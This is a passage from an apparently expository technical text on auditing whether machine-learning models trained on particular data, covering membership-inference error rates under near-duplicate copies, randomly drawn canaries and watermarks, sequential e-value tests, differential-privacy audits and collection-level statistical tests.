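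Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), who introduced the two-classifier correction in *PANORAMIA*, acknowledge this limitation. They measure how much a model leaks about its training data, on a scale where zero means no leakage. For one image classifier, the attack showed that leakage and the generator's flaws together came to at least 2.76, and a baseline that never saw the audited model showed that the flaws alone came to at least 2.44. They report the difference, about 0.3, as leakage. But 2.44 is only a minimum, and if the flaws really came to 2.76, the model might have leaked nothing, so Kazmi and colleagues say their result is not a true lower bound on leakage.

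In practice their estimates were mostly cautious. When they tested image and language models with 10,000 records each, the estimate was never higher than the one they got with real non-members. With more records, the estimate for one overfitted image classifier rose to 2.62, above the 2.23 they got with the smaller number of real non-members available. This may not be an overestimate, since 2.23 is only a lower bound. They also strengthened the baseline by giving it the loss of a second model, trained only on generated data. An auditor of language models could similarly give the text-only classifier the scores of a capable model known not to have trained on the collection. This would make it harder to mistake signs of machine writing for evidence of training, though the audited model's scores might still reflect signs that the second model's scores do not.

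## What counts as not having been trained on

Known non-members and machine-made counterparts both show how the model scores texts it did not train on. But training data that lacks a text may still contain similar ones. If the developer did not train on the publisher's harbour notice, the training data may have contained a local newspaper's version with two words changed, other people's posts about the closure, or nothing about the closure at all. The null hypothesis that the developer did not train on this notice is true in each case, but the model will probably predict the notice better if it trained on the newspaper's version or the posts.

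An auditor who calibrates on articles published after the training cutoff measures the false-positive rate only for articles with no copies or discussion in the training data, because none could exist before publication. An article from 2019 that the developer did not use may still have dozens of copies in the training data.

### The four worlds

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, separate two facts: whether the training data contained the record itself, and whether it contained any of the record's near-duplicate family, meaning non-identical copies such as syndicated or lightly edited versions. Together these give four possible worlds:

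| World | The record itself | A near copy |
|---|---|---|
| H₀₀ | Absent | Absent |
| H₁₀ | Present | Absent |
| H₀₁ | Absent | Present |
| H₁₁ | Present | Present |

A standard audit compares H₁₀ with H₀₀. But "the developer did not train on this record" is true in both H₀₀ and H₀₁, which makes it a composite null hypothesis, one that covers more than one situation. A test keeps its promised error rate only if it does so in both worlds:

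worst-case FPR = the larger of Pr(accusation in H₀₀) and Pr(accusation in H₀₁)

Calibrating on H₀₀ limits only the probability of an accusation in H₀₀. The probability in H₀₁ could be as high as 100%, whatever the membership score and however the auditor defines a near copy. If a share π of the unused candidates have a near copy in the training data, then

average FPR = (1 − π) × Pr(accusation in H₀₀) + π × Pr(accusation in H₀₁)

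Zhang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining the null hypothesis with a coin toss that leaves any near copies in place. But an auditor who trains shadow models on other data does not know which near copies to include.

### How near copies affect the error rate

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues took 256-token passages from CC-News, a collection of news articles. They defined the similarity of two passages as the fraction of all their distinct five-token sequences that occur in both. They selected 200 passages with near copies, nearly all with a similarity of at least 0.5, and 100 control passages without any. They then fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B 128 times. In every run they randomly chose which of the selected passages to include, and in half of the runs they also included the near copies. They audited the models with LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, which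 they calibrated for each passage on models that had not seen its near copies.

The attack separated members from non-members almost perfectly when the training data contained no near copies. When near copies were present, it flagged 99.7% of non-members at a nominal FPR of 1%. It flagged members about equally often, so a flag no longer indicated whether the passage itself was in the training data.

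A single threshold for all passages, instead of one for each, flagged 61% of the absent passages at a nominal 1%. At a nominal 5%, the results for a single threshold were:

| Training data contained | Share of passages flagged |
|---|---|
| Neither the passage nor a near copy | 5%, by design |
| Only the passage | 34% |
| Only near copies | 88% |
| Both | 99% |

Near copies alone led to more accusations than the passage alone. A likely reason is that a family could contribute up to eight near copies, while the passage itself appeared only once. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy adds to a model's memory of a 100-token text. In four small language models, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, so two such copies leave a stronger trace than one exact copy.

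At the nominal 5% level, the test flagged only 1.2% of control passages that were not in the training data, so the threshold was not simply too lenient. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using 56 passages with near copies and 32 controls. At the nominal 1% level, near copies raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%, while the rate for the controls was 1.9%.

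Other membership scores had the same problem. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, Min-K% flagged 97% of the CC-News passages that were absent from training but had near copies there. A score that compares each passage with its own machine-made paraphrases still flagged 58%, because near copies make the original wording more predictable without doing the same for the paraphrases.

These experiments used fine-tuning on a few thousand passages, which leaves a much stronger trace than pre-training, so the exact rates may not apply to a commercial model's pre-training data. But there are signs of a similar effect in pre-training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, for example, the arXiv papers became more predictable even though the researchers never inserted them.

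### How many records have a near copy

Suppose 5% of a publisher's unused articles have a near copy in the training data. If the CC-News rate applied to them, a test with a nominal FPR of 1% would have an actual rate of

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99.7% = 5.9%

Among 10,000 unused articles, the publisher would make about 590 false accusations instead of 100, and nearly 500 of them would concern the 500 articles with near copies. If the false-positive rate for those 500 articles were 61%, the rate for a single threshold, the overall false-positive rate would still be 4%.

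Even after deduplication, 5% of held-out documents could plausibly have near copies in the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a deduplicated corpus of Polish texts from before 1918. Of 2,944 documents sampled for a held-out set, 180 (about 6%) still had at least half their content in the training data. Web data starts with many more copies. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, deduplication reduced the model's web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion, though many of the deleted documents were exact copies. For a newspaper that prints mostly agency stories, the share with near copies could be far above 5%.

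Deduplication often misses near copies because its similarity threshold is high. A 100-token text has 96 five-token sequences. Replacing three scattered tokens changes 15 of them, so the two versions share 81 of their 111 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.73. A filter set at 0.8, a common choice, would keep both. Liu and colleagues tested such a filter by removing every family with a similarity of 0.8 or more and fine-tuning again. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the audit still flagged 92% of passages absent from the training data whose closest near copy had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% of those between 0.7 and 0.8.

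Deduplication can even create the problem. If a filter finds the publisher's story on several websites and keeps only another site's version, the training data will lack the publisher's own version but still contain a near copy.

No fixed amount of overlap cleanly separates texts a model trained on from texts it did not. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could produce word for word from the first. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, and it could still complete up to 40% of them. For every one of these completed passages that they looked up, they found near copies in the data. When they instead deleted all text sharing any five consecutive tokens with a passage, the retrained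 model completed only about 1%, and a larger share of these were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can therefore complete a passage word for word, at least at this length, after training only on near copies of it.

If near copies in the training data are as common for calibration records as for unused candidates, the overall FPR is correct, but it may differ greatly between candidates with and without near copies. Suppose that 5% of each group have near copies and that these records score higher than all the others. A test at a 1% FPR then flags about 20% of the unused candidates with near copies and almost none of those without. It also misses members without near copies, unless they score as high as the unused candidates with them.

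### Paraphrases and similar records

Liu and colleagues replaced the CC-News families with machine-written paraphrases that had almost no five-word sequences in common with the original passages. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 10%, compared with 88% for the natural near copies. Shilov and colleagues likewise found that memorisation depended mainly on shared tokens. When they replaced tokens in a copy, it made little difference whether the new tokens preserved the meaning.

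The effect of paraphrases may be larger in other settings. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 for several passes on a different news collection, AG-News, membership scores separated models that had seen paraphrases of a text from models that had not, with an AUC of 0.89. The effect may also depend on model size. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the parameter changes that a text and its translation would cause in training. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English texts, but they became more similar as models grew more capable. Kazdan and colleagues did not test membership scores, but their result suggests that the 10% rate may not hold for the largest models.

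A text or image can also resemble a member without being a version of it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) imagines a trial in which an auditor accuses a developer of training on certain images. The developer finds similar images that everyone agrees were not in the training data, and shows that the auditor's test flags too many of them.

They tested this on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using similar images from another public collection. The false-positive rate of one attack was about 1,800 times higher on these images than on the auditor's own non-members. For LiRA, the rate rose from 0.034% to about 1.1% on one classifier and from 0.011% to about 1.1% on another. A rate of 1.1% is far above the 0.03% an auditor might have promised, but LiRA still correctly identified about 99% of the similar images as non-members. Similar images therefore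 caused far fewer problems here than near copies did in the news experiment, though the two experiments used different kinds of model.

Rezaei and Liu compare the usual way of testing attacks with older studies of firearm matching. In those studies, the examiners' options always included the gun that had fired the ammunition, and the false-positive rate was 0.02%. In a study that allowed the right gun to be missing, the rate was 1.5%. Similarly, a membership test may look reliable on a benchmark that contains the actual members but few similar non-members. DNA analysts already adjust for this kind of problem by calculating the chance of a random match within the relevant population.

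### Texts about the work

In the Harry Potter example from Zhang and colleagues, fan pages and reviews make the published text more predictable even though they neither copy nor paraphrase it. A search for near copies would miss them, because a review may share almost no five-token sequences with the novel.

Removing the novel from the training data does not remove the effects of its publication on the rest of the web. To measure the false-positive rate correctly, an auditor would have to work out what the web would contain if Rowling had chosen another name for her hero, including the novels' influence on what parents name their children, and then train a model on that web. The auditor would have to repeat this for every possible name. A random, meaningless mark avoids this problem because people are unlikely to write about it.

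Zhang and colleagues also note that authors suing OpenAI offered ChatGPT's ability to summarise a book as evidence that OpenAI had trained on it. The model could have learned the plot from the book's Wikipedia page. Zhang and colleagues do not show how much such secondary text would affect a membership score. The effect probably depends on how much people have written about the work.

### Claims that allow for near copies

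The publisher can solve the near-copy problem by changing the claim and keeping the test. If it claims that the developer trained on the notice *or a near copy of it*, the null hypothesis is H₀₀ alone, the case the auditor calibrated on. The flagged CC-News passages that were absent from the training data but had near copies in it would then count as correct findings.

A family of near copies also leaves a trace that is easy to detect. When the CC-News passage itself was absent, the loss separated models trained on near copies from models that were not, with an AUC of 0.98. But the AUC does not bound the error rate. On WikiText-103, a test for near copies at a nominal FPR of 5% detected 88% of the families, but its measured FPR was 11%. The publisher still needs a fair calibration set and must define a near copy before seeing the scores. A broad definition makes the claim easier to support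 but less informative.

An auditor who knows the family can still test whether the exact record was trained on by including the near copies in every reference model's training data, which compares H₁₁ with H₀₁. On WikiText-103, this restored almost perfect separation, with an AUC of about 0.995. On CC-News, at a nominal FPR of 1%, the audit detected 64% of members with a measured FPR of 2%. This works because training on the exact record lowers a language model's loss on it further, even if the model was also trained on near copies.

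The method failed for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with near copies in every reference model's training data, the audit flagged 11% of members and 11% of non-members. The training objective appears to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same AG-News texts and paraphrases under two objectives. The AUC for the exact record was 1.00 when the model was trained to predict the next token and 0.53 when it was trained to classify the texts.

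Even for language models, the auditor needs to know most of the family. Liu and colleagues varied how many of the eight near copies in the audited model's data the auditor knew about, at a nominal FPR of 5%:

| Near copies known | Actual FPR | Members detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | 19% | 84% |
| 4 | 6% | 56% |
| 8 | 5% | 50% |

A publisher might find most copies of a story with a search engine, but it would not know which the developer had collected. It could instead set a threshold strict enough for both H₀₀ and H₀₁. On CC-News, such a threshold reduced the worst-case FPR from 88% to 5%. But the share of members detected fell from 34% to zero without near copies in the training data, and from 99% to 17% with them. If an auditor cannot rule out near copies or account for them, Liu and colleagues recommend giving no verdict on the exact record and reporting only the finding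 about the family.

### Which claim a dispute needs

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that copyright protects expression, not only exact duplicates. A syndicated version contains most of the publisher's sentences, so evidence that the developer trained on the family may be enough to show that it used the publisher's expression. The evidence does not show where the developer got the text, which matters if another newspaper had the right to license the story or if the publisher alleges that the developer copied it from behind a paywall.

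The publisher would need other evidence, such as access logs or an inspection of the training data, to establish the source. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court relied only on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

A benchmark maker often needs to know only whether a model was trained on some version of a test question, because a model trained on a lightly edited version may also answer the original from memory.

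In a privacy complaint, the family must consist of records about the same person. A lightly edited copy of a patient's hospital file can reveal as much as the original, so the patient may not care which version the developer trained on. But hospitals often use standard forms, so two patients' files may share most of their wording. If the auditor defines the family by wording alone, a positive result may only mean that the developer trained on another patient's file.

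## Random marks placed before publication

Before publishing a text or image, a publisher can draw a mark, also called a canary, at random from a list of alternatives, insert it, and keep the list. It can later check whether the audited model favours that mark over the others. The unused marks are a fair comparison because chance alone decided which one was inserted, so the publisher does not need to search for comparable non-members.

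### The ranking lemma

Suppose the list has N possible marks and the publisher draws each with probability 1/N. It later computes the model's loss on all of them. The rank of a mark is the number of marks, including itself, whose loss is no higher than its own, so a mark with a lower loss than all the others has rank 1. The publisher accuses the developer if the drawn mark has a rank of k or less. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the draw was independent of everything that went into the model, then

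Pr(rank of the drawn mark ≤ k) ≤ k/N

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any model that the developer might have trained. Its losses determine the rank of every mark, and at most k of the N marks can have a rank of k or less. Ties can only reduce that number.
2. The draw did not affect this model, so the drawn mark is equally likely to be any of the N. The chance that it has a rank of k or less is therefore at most k/N.
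3. This is true of every possible model, so it is also true on average over all of them.

The publisher does not need to know the training data, the architecture or the training procedure, because the bound holds for each model separately. Some marks may be much easier for a model to predict than others, but the publisher was no more likely to draw those. The bound applies to a random-choice rate, which is an average over the marks that the publisher might have drawn.

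Zhang and colleagues suggest random nine-digit identifiers for news articles, which gives a billion possible marks. If the identifier drawn is among the 10 million with the lowest loss, the publisher can accuse the developer with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. If it has the lowest loss of all, the bound is one in a billion.

Computing a billion losses would take a lot of compute, so the publisher can draw 999 other identifiers at random and use them as the calibration set for a conformal p-value. If the model was not trained on the published identifier, all 1,000 are exchangeable. Drawing more identifiers would allow smaller p-values and require only extra queries, whereas known non-members can be hard to find.

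The lemma requires a uniform draw, which a random-number generator can provide. It also requires that the mark did not influence the training data by some other route, as the name "Harry Potter" would. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a meaningless string in a place that only a crawler is likely to read, such as a hidden element in the page's code. The publisher should also record the list of alternatives, or the rule for generating them, before the model exists. Otherwise the developer could suspect the publisher of choosing alternatives to which the model assigns low probability.

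### Several versions, one published at random

The mark can also be a small change to the work itself. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) make two versions of each image by adding a faint pattern to the pixels for one and subtracting it for the other. No pixel changes by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each image, the owner publishes one version, chosen by a coin toss, and keeps the other secret.

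To audit a model, the owner computes a membership score for both versions of each image and counts a win if the published version scores higher. If the model did not train on the published images, each comparison is a fair coin toss, so the number of wins follows a binomial distribution. With 100 images, 59 or more wins occur by chance 4.4% of the time, so 59 wins are enough for an accusation at the 5% level.

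Huang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with a 5% bound on false detection. When the owner had marked 10% of the training images, they detected the use of the data in all 20 experiments on each of three datasets, and the marks reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Detection became harder when the owner contributed less of the data. These are the results when the classifier returned only a label and the auditor did not know the correct one:

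| Share of training images marked | Detected on CIFAR-10 | Detected on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2% | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 5% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In *Anonymity Unveiled*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) repeated the CIFAR-100 test with only 0.1% of the images marked. Detection fell to 20% when the model returned its full output and to 5% when it returned only labels. Accusing developers at random 5% of the time would match the label-only result. Most photographers would own far less than 0.1% of the images in a training set collected from the web.

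Huang and colleagues had no false detections in 20 experiments with models not trained on the marked images. At 95% confidence, that count alone shows only that the false-positive rate is below about 14%, so the 5% guarantee depends on the proof. They also report strong results for the language model Llama 2 and for CLIP, a model that links images to text.

With only two versions, a single image cannot give a p-value below 0.5. *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2025) extends the same researchers' earlier approach to individual images, again with a tunable bound on false detection. The paper also uses this extension to check two unlearning methods, which are supposed to remove chosen images' influence from a trained model. Neither method fully succeeded on image classifiers or CLIP.

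Creating more versions of each work gives more information per work, which helps owners of small collections. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this to code. For each file, a language model suggests plausible new names for one local variable, which changes the text but not what the program does. The author publishes the file with a randomly chosen variable name. The auditor later ranks the published version among all the versions by the audited model's loss and adds up the ranks across files. Longer files can carry several marks.

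Suppose an author has ten files with ten versions each. If the model did not train on them, each published version is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, so the ten ranks add up to 55 on average. The probability that they add up to 39 or less is about 4.4%, so an average rank of 3.9 or lower would support an accusation at the 5% level. With only two versions of each file, the published version would have to rank first for at least nine of the ten files.

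With the false-positive rate bounded at 5%, Qu and colleagues detected more than 90% of the small repositories that the developer had used, while the best earlier method detected about 54%. They call their bound an "FDR guarantee", but define it as the probability of accusing a model that did not use the repository, which is a false-positive rate. The test needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services rarely return, so Qu and colleagues suggest that a court could order the developer to disclose them.

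### Random strings and lookalike characters

A publisher can also put one mark into many documents. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, append the same random string to every document in a collection, then compare the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. They trained small language models on 100 million tokens to see what makes the test powerful. Marking more documents lowered the loss on the string, with little further gain beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped, because their average loss varies less by chance.

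Their second mark, which readers cannot see, replaces some letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Drawing a separate pattern of replacements for every word made the mark stronger than drawing a single pattern for the whole collection, but this version became weaker when several owners used it. Most words have only a few possible patterns, so the training data soon contained many of the alternatives too, and the published pattern stood out less. The overlap does not increase false accusations, because the owners draw their patterns independently.

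Training on more data weakened the random-string mark in a model with 70 million parameters, but hardly affected it in one with 410 million. To test a much larger model, Wei and colleagues looked for hashes in the public training data of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Hashes are long codes that programs compute from files, and they look almost random, so they can serve as marks that nobody planted. The model reliably showed a lower loss on hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. Some of the longest hashes were very easy to detect after only 12 occurrences. Two others were hard to detect despite many occurrences, because nearly all of those occurrences were in one document and so reached the model in fewer training steps.

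The loss on the mark was often lower than the loss on every alternative Wei and colleagues sampled, so they mostly report how many standard deviations it lies below the average for the alternatives. Converting that distance into a p-value would again require extrapolating from a normal curve, whereas using the mark's rank among the alternatives does not.

### Copyright traps and watermarked text

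In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted machine-written passages into public-domain books, much as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. The books became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. For comparison, the researchers generated more passages in the same way and kept them out of the data.

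Passages repeated 100 times in a book were undetectable, but a 100-token passage repeated 1,000 times was detectable with an AUC of 0.748. Unusual passages were easier to detect (AUC of about 0.8) than predictable ones (about 0.65). The books averaged about 98,000 tokens, so adding 1,000 copies of a 100-token passage would roughly double the length of a typical book, and a publisher would have to hide the copies from readers.

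These traps needed far more repetition than the hashes in BLOOM. CroissantLLM is much smaller than BLOOM and was trained on about nine times as much data, and experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that both differences should weaken a mark. Meeus and colleagues also put all the copies of a trap into one book, and the hashes concentrated in one document were hard to detect too. A publisher's 1,000 copies should therefore be easier to detect if they are spread across many articles.

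Zhang and colleagues point out that the trap experiment did not use a rank-based test or bound the false-positive rate. An author could do both by drawing the trap at random from a set of generated passages and ranking it against the others. *LexiMark* (2025), which replaces unpredictable words with even less predictable synonyms, also reports its results as AUCs. Its changes are harder to spot than a random string, but the ranking lemma would apply only if the publisher chose at random among several synonyms.

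Watermarking can mark all the text a language model writes. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the writing model slightly favours green tokens. If the developer trains the audited model on enough of this text, that model may also favour green tokens. Zhang and colleagues treat the key as a canary. They cite a text with 28 green tokens where about 9 would be expected. The probability of this result is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ if a person wrote the text without the key.

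That probability concerns who wrote the text. To test for training, the auditor must look for a preference for green words in the audited model's output, using prompts that contain no watermarked text, because a model can copy green words from its prompt. The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, which is false when phrases repeat. An auditor can avoid that assumption by counting green words under many other randomly drawn keys and ranking the real key's count among theirs.

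According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have detected training when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. A company's chatbot answers might make up 5% of a competitor's fine-tuning data, but a newspaper's articles would make up a far smaller share of a pre-training set. To watermark its articles, the newspaper would also have to let a language model write or rewrite them.

### A faulty count of false positives

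A random mark gives a valid bound only if the auditor compares it with enough alternatives. Chen and Pattabiraman found an error in a marking method that Emily Wenger and colleagues published in 2024. In this method, the data owner blends a faint feature into images of one class, such as cats. The auditor then adds the same feature to unrelated images and checks whether this feature raises the model's probability for "cat" more than another feature does.

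To count true positives, Wenger and colleagues compared a feature from the training data with an unused one. To count false positives, they reversed this comparison and tested whether the unused feature had a stronger effect than the trained one, when they should have compared two unused features. The unused feature almost never had the stronger effect, so they reported a false-positive rate of 0%. When Chen and Pattabiraman reran the code with two unused features, the rate was 35.8%. A much stricter significance threshold reduced it to 1.9% but also lowered the true-positive rate from 99.6% to 86.4%.

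The rate is high because a model responds somewhat differently to any two features, even if it trained on neither, and a test over many images will detect the difference. But those images all test the same pair of features, and the owner made only one random draw. By the ranking lemma, a comparison with a single alternative cannot support a bound below 50%, however many images the auditor uses. Chen and Pattabiraman recommend measuring the effects of many unused features and using them to set the threshold.

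MembershipTracker marks a user's images with coloured stripes and noise, then averages the model's loss over those images. It detected 100% of users on average, with no false positives, even though each user had marked at most 0.1% of the training images. However, it sets its threshold using known non-members, so its error rate again depends on whether those non-members are comparable to the user's images.

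### Checking results as they come in

Every query costs money, so an owner with thousands of marked images might test one pair at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, this leads to too many false accusations. Suppose the owner recalculates the binomial p-value after each pair and makes an accusation if it is ever 5% or less. For a model that never used the images, the chance of a false accusation within the first 20 pairs is 9.9%. With an unlimited supply of pairs, a false accusation is certain to happen eventually, because the p-value will at some point fall to 5% or less by chance.

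E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the return on a fair bet. Suppose the owner starts with 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss. If wins and losses are equally likely, the average factor is 1, so the owner cannot expect to make money. The owner accuses the developer if the total ever reaches 20. One loss followed by nine wins gives 19.2, which is just too low, and a tenth win raises the total to 28.8.

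Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. Suppose the owner stops betting as soon as the total reaches 20. The bets are fair, so the expected total is still at most 1, but it would be above 1 if the total reached 20 more than 5% of the time. This bound is Ville's inequality, and in general it allows an accusation at level α when the total reaches 1/α.

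The size of the bets affects the power. If the published version wins 60% of the time, bets with factors of 1.5 and 0.5 tend to lose money. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the balance would typically reach 20 after about 150 pairs. The owner can adjust the bets as results come in, provided each bet is fixed before its result is known. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test whether an algorithm meets its privacy guarantee. It detected violations with a few hundred samples where earlier tests needed 50,000.

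Huang and colleagues use a related method for their pairs of images. The owner queries the pairs in random order and, after each one, updates a confidence interval for the number of wins among all N pairs. With 97.5% probability, all of these intervals contain the true number. The owner accuses the model's developer once the lower end of the interval reaches a threshold that an innocent model's total would reach at most 2.5% of the time. The two 2.5% risks add up to the 5% bound. With 5,000 pairs, the threshold is 2,638 wins, or 52.8%. On CIFAR-100, the owner needed to query about 100 to 300 of the 5,000 pairs on average.

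An owner who tests each new version of a commercial model also has more chances to make a false accusation. Multiplying the e-values from different versions would not be valid, because the owner would be betting on the same coin tosses again after seeing how they relate to an earlier version. The owner can instead simply divide the 5% false-positive limit among the planned tests, for example 1% for each of five versions.

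### Coin tosses by the developer

Developers can randomise too, by tossing a coin to decide whether each of many test records goes into the training set. They usually do this to check differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of an algorithm. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

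Pr(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S, without the record) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If S is the set of models for which a membership test would flag the record, the two probabilities are the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any test with an FPR of 1% has a TPR of at most 2.718 × 1%, or 2.7%. Both rates are retraining rates. This bound covers only one record. If a publisher puts the same mark into five articles and each article counts as a separate record, the factor grows from e to e⁵, or about 148, and the bound no longer limits a test with an FPR of 1%.

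An auditor can use the inequality in the other direction. If a test has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, and δ = 0, then ε must be at least log(10), or 2.3. Estimating these rates for one record used to require hundreds of training runs. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, need only one run, because they randomise many records at once:

1. Choose m test records and toss a separate fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
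2. Train the model once, on the included test records and the rest of the data.
3. Compute a membership score for every test record. Guess that the highest-scoring records were included and the lowest-scoring ones excluded, and make no guess about those in between.
4. Count the correct guesses.

The guesses all depend on the same model, so they are not independent. Steinke and colleagues deal with this by working with the coin tosses, which are independent. Suppose δ = 0 and someone reveals the coins one at a time. Even given the trained model and all the coins revealed so far, differential privacy limits the odds on the next coin to at most e^ε to 1. Each guess is therefore correct with probability at most

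e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

whatever happened with the earlier guesses. The total number of correct guesses is then no more likely to be large than in a binomial distribution with that probability. When δ is above zero, the bound has a small extra term.

If ε = 1, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being correct. The probability of getting 81 or more of 100 guesses right is then below 5%, so an auditor who got that many right could reject the claim that ε is 1 or less. Steinke and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with an algorithm proven to have an ε of at most 4. Their audit showed that ε was at least 1.8. The auditor could see the model's parameters throughout training, and the test records reduced the model's accuracy by less than five percentage points.

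*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) uses a series of model releases to make such audits more powerful. The auditor chooses when to insert a test record and compares the releases just before and just after the insertion. The record's trace is easier to detect in this comparison than in the final model, where later training data dilutes it.

These methods audit an algorithm and cannot establish whether a developer used a publisher's article. *UniAud* (2025) separates audits that look for implementation errors from audits that measure the leakage of a particular training run, but neither kind can do this. The developer did not decide at random whether to include the article, and an ε of at least 1.8 shows only that some records can leave a trace. A reliable upper limit on ε is more relevant to the publisher, because it can show in advance that a test on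 a single article would almost never succeed.

### Where marks fail

A publisher cannot mark articles that are already online, so this approach does not help with most of the works in current lawsuits. The publisher can add marks to new editions of old articles, but a positive result would apply only to copies the developer collected after the change.

Ordinary data cleaning can also remove a mark. Software that extracts visible text from web pages may drop hidden strings, and a filter that standardises characters may undo lookalike letters. Deduplication is a particular problem because it removes identical copies, and detection often depends on repetition. Shilov and colleagues suggest repeating a trap with small changes instead, since altered copies still add to a model's memory of a text. They do not expect current quality filters to remove such traps, but they have not tested the many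 filters in use. For a valid test, the publisher would have to draw the original trap at random and treat the alternatives in the same way.

A developer can also remove marks deliberately. Zonghao Huang's dissertation, *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (2026), describes AcidWash, a method for cleaning marked training data so that audits are less likely to detect its use, while keeping the model useful. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that stopping training early or using differential privacy also weakens detection, but makes the model significantly less accurate.

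Losing a mark reduces power but does not cause false accusations. If the developer strips out the mark and trains on the rest of the article, the drawn mark is as likely as any other to have a low loss.

If another website reposts the article with its mark, a developer that never visited the publisher's site may still train on the mark. The publisher's test would correctly show that the mark reached the training data, but not how it got there. The publisher could learn more by drawing separate marks for its public pages, its paywalled pages and each licensed partner. A strong result for the paywalled mark alone would suggest that the text came from behind the paywall, though a subscriber might have reposted it.

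## One document or a whole collection

Few publishers marked their articles before developers collected them, and a membership score for one unmarked article rarely supports an accusation. A publisher with hundreds of articles can instead test whether the developer trained on the collection. This test can combine weak evidence from all the articles, but a positive result would not identify any particular article as training data.

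### Why weak evidence adds up

Suppose the publisher pairs each suspected article with a comparable one that the developer certainly did not use, and measures how much higher the suspected article's log-probability per token is. Training on an article raises this difference by 0.022 on average, but differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 0.031 for other reasons. A single difference of 0.022 is therefore unremarkable. In the mean of n independent pairs, the chance variation partly cancels out. The standard deviation of that mean, called the standard error, is

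standard error = 0.031/√n

| Pairs | Standard error | Expected mean, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 1.4 |
| 13 | 0.0086 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.0031 | 7.1 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if the mean is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the expected mean must lie another 0.842 standard errors above the cut-off. If d is the average effect divided by the standard deviation, the publisher therefore needs

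n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/d)²

Here d is 0.71, so n is 12.3 and 13 pairs are enough. Stricter limits on false positives raise the number only to 20 pairs at the 1% level and 31 at 0.1%. Dilution raises it much more. If the developer used only a tenth of the suspected articles, the average effect would be a tenth as large, and the publisher would need about 1,200 pairs.

Averaging removes only chance variation that is independent between pairs. If any two differences have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because the articles share subjects, 100 pairs give only about as much information as 17 independent ones. Averaging does not shrink a systematic difference. Suppose the suspected articles were not used in training but are more predictable than their partners by 0.01 for some other reason. A test at the 5% level would then give a false positive 31% of the time with 13 pairs and 94% with 100.

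### The OLMo 2 experiment

The effect and standard deviation in this example are rounded from the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the best evidence so far on how many documents a collection test needs. They re-ran a 50-billion-token training stage and tossed a coin to decide which document in each of 7,814 matched pairs to insert. The inserted documents replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks.

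The Allen Institute's released run, which used the same random seed, shows how the model would have scored the documents without the insertions. The researchers calculated each document's gain in log-probability per token from the released run to their own, then compared it with the gain of the document's partner.

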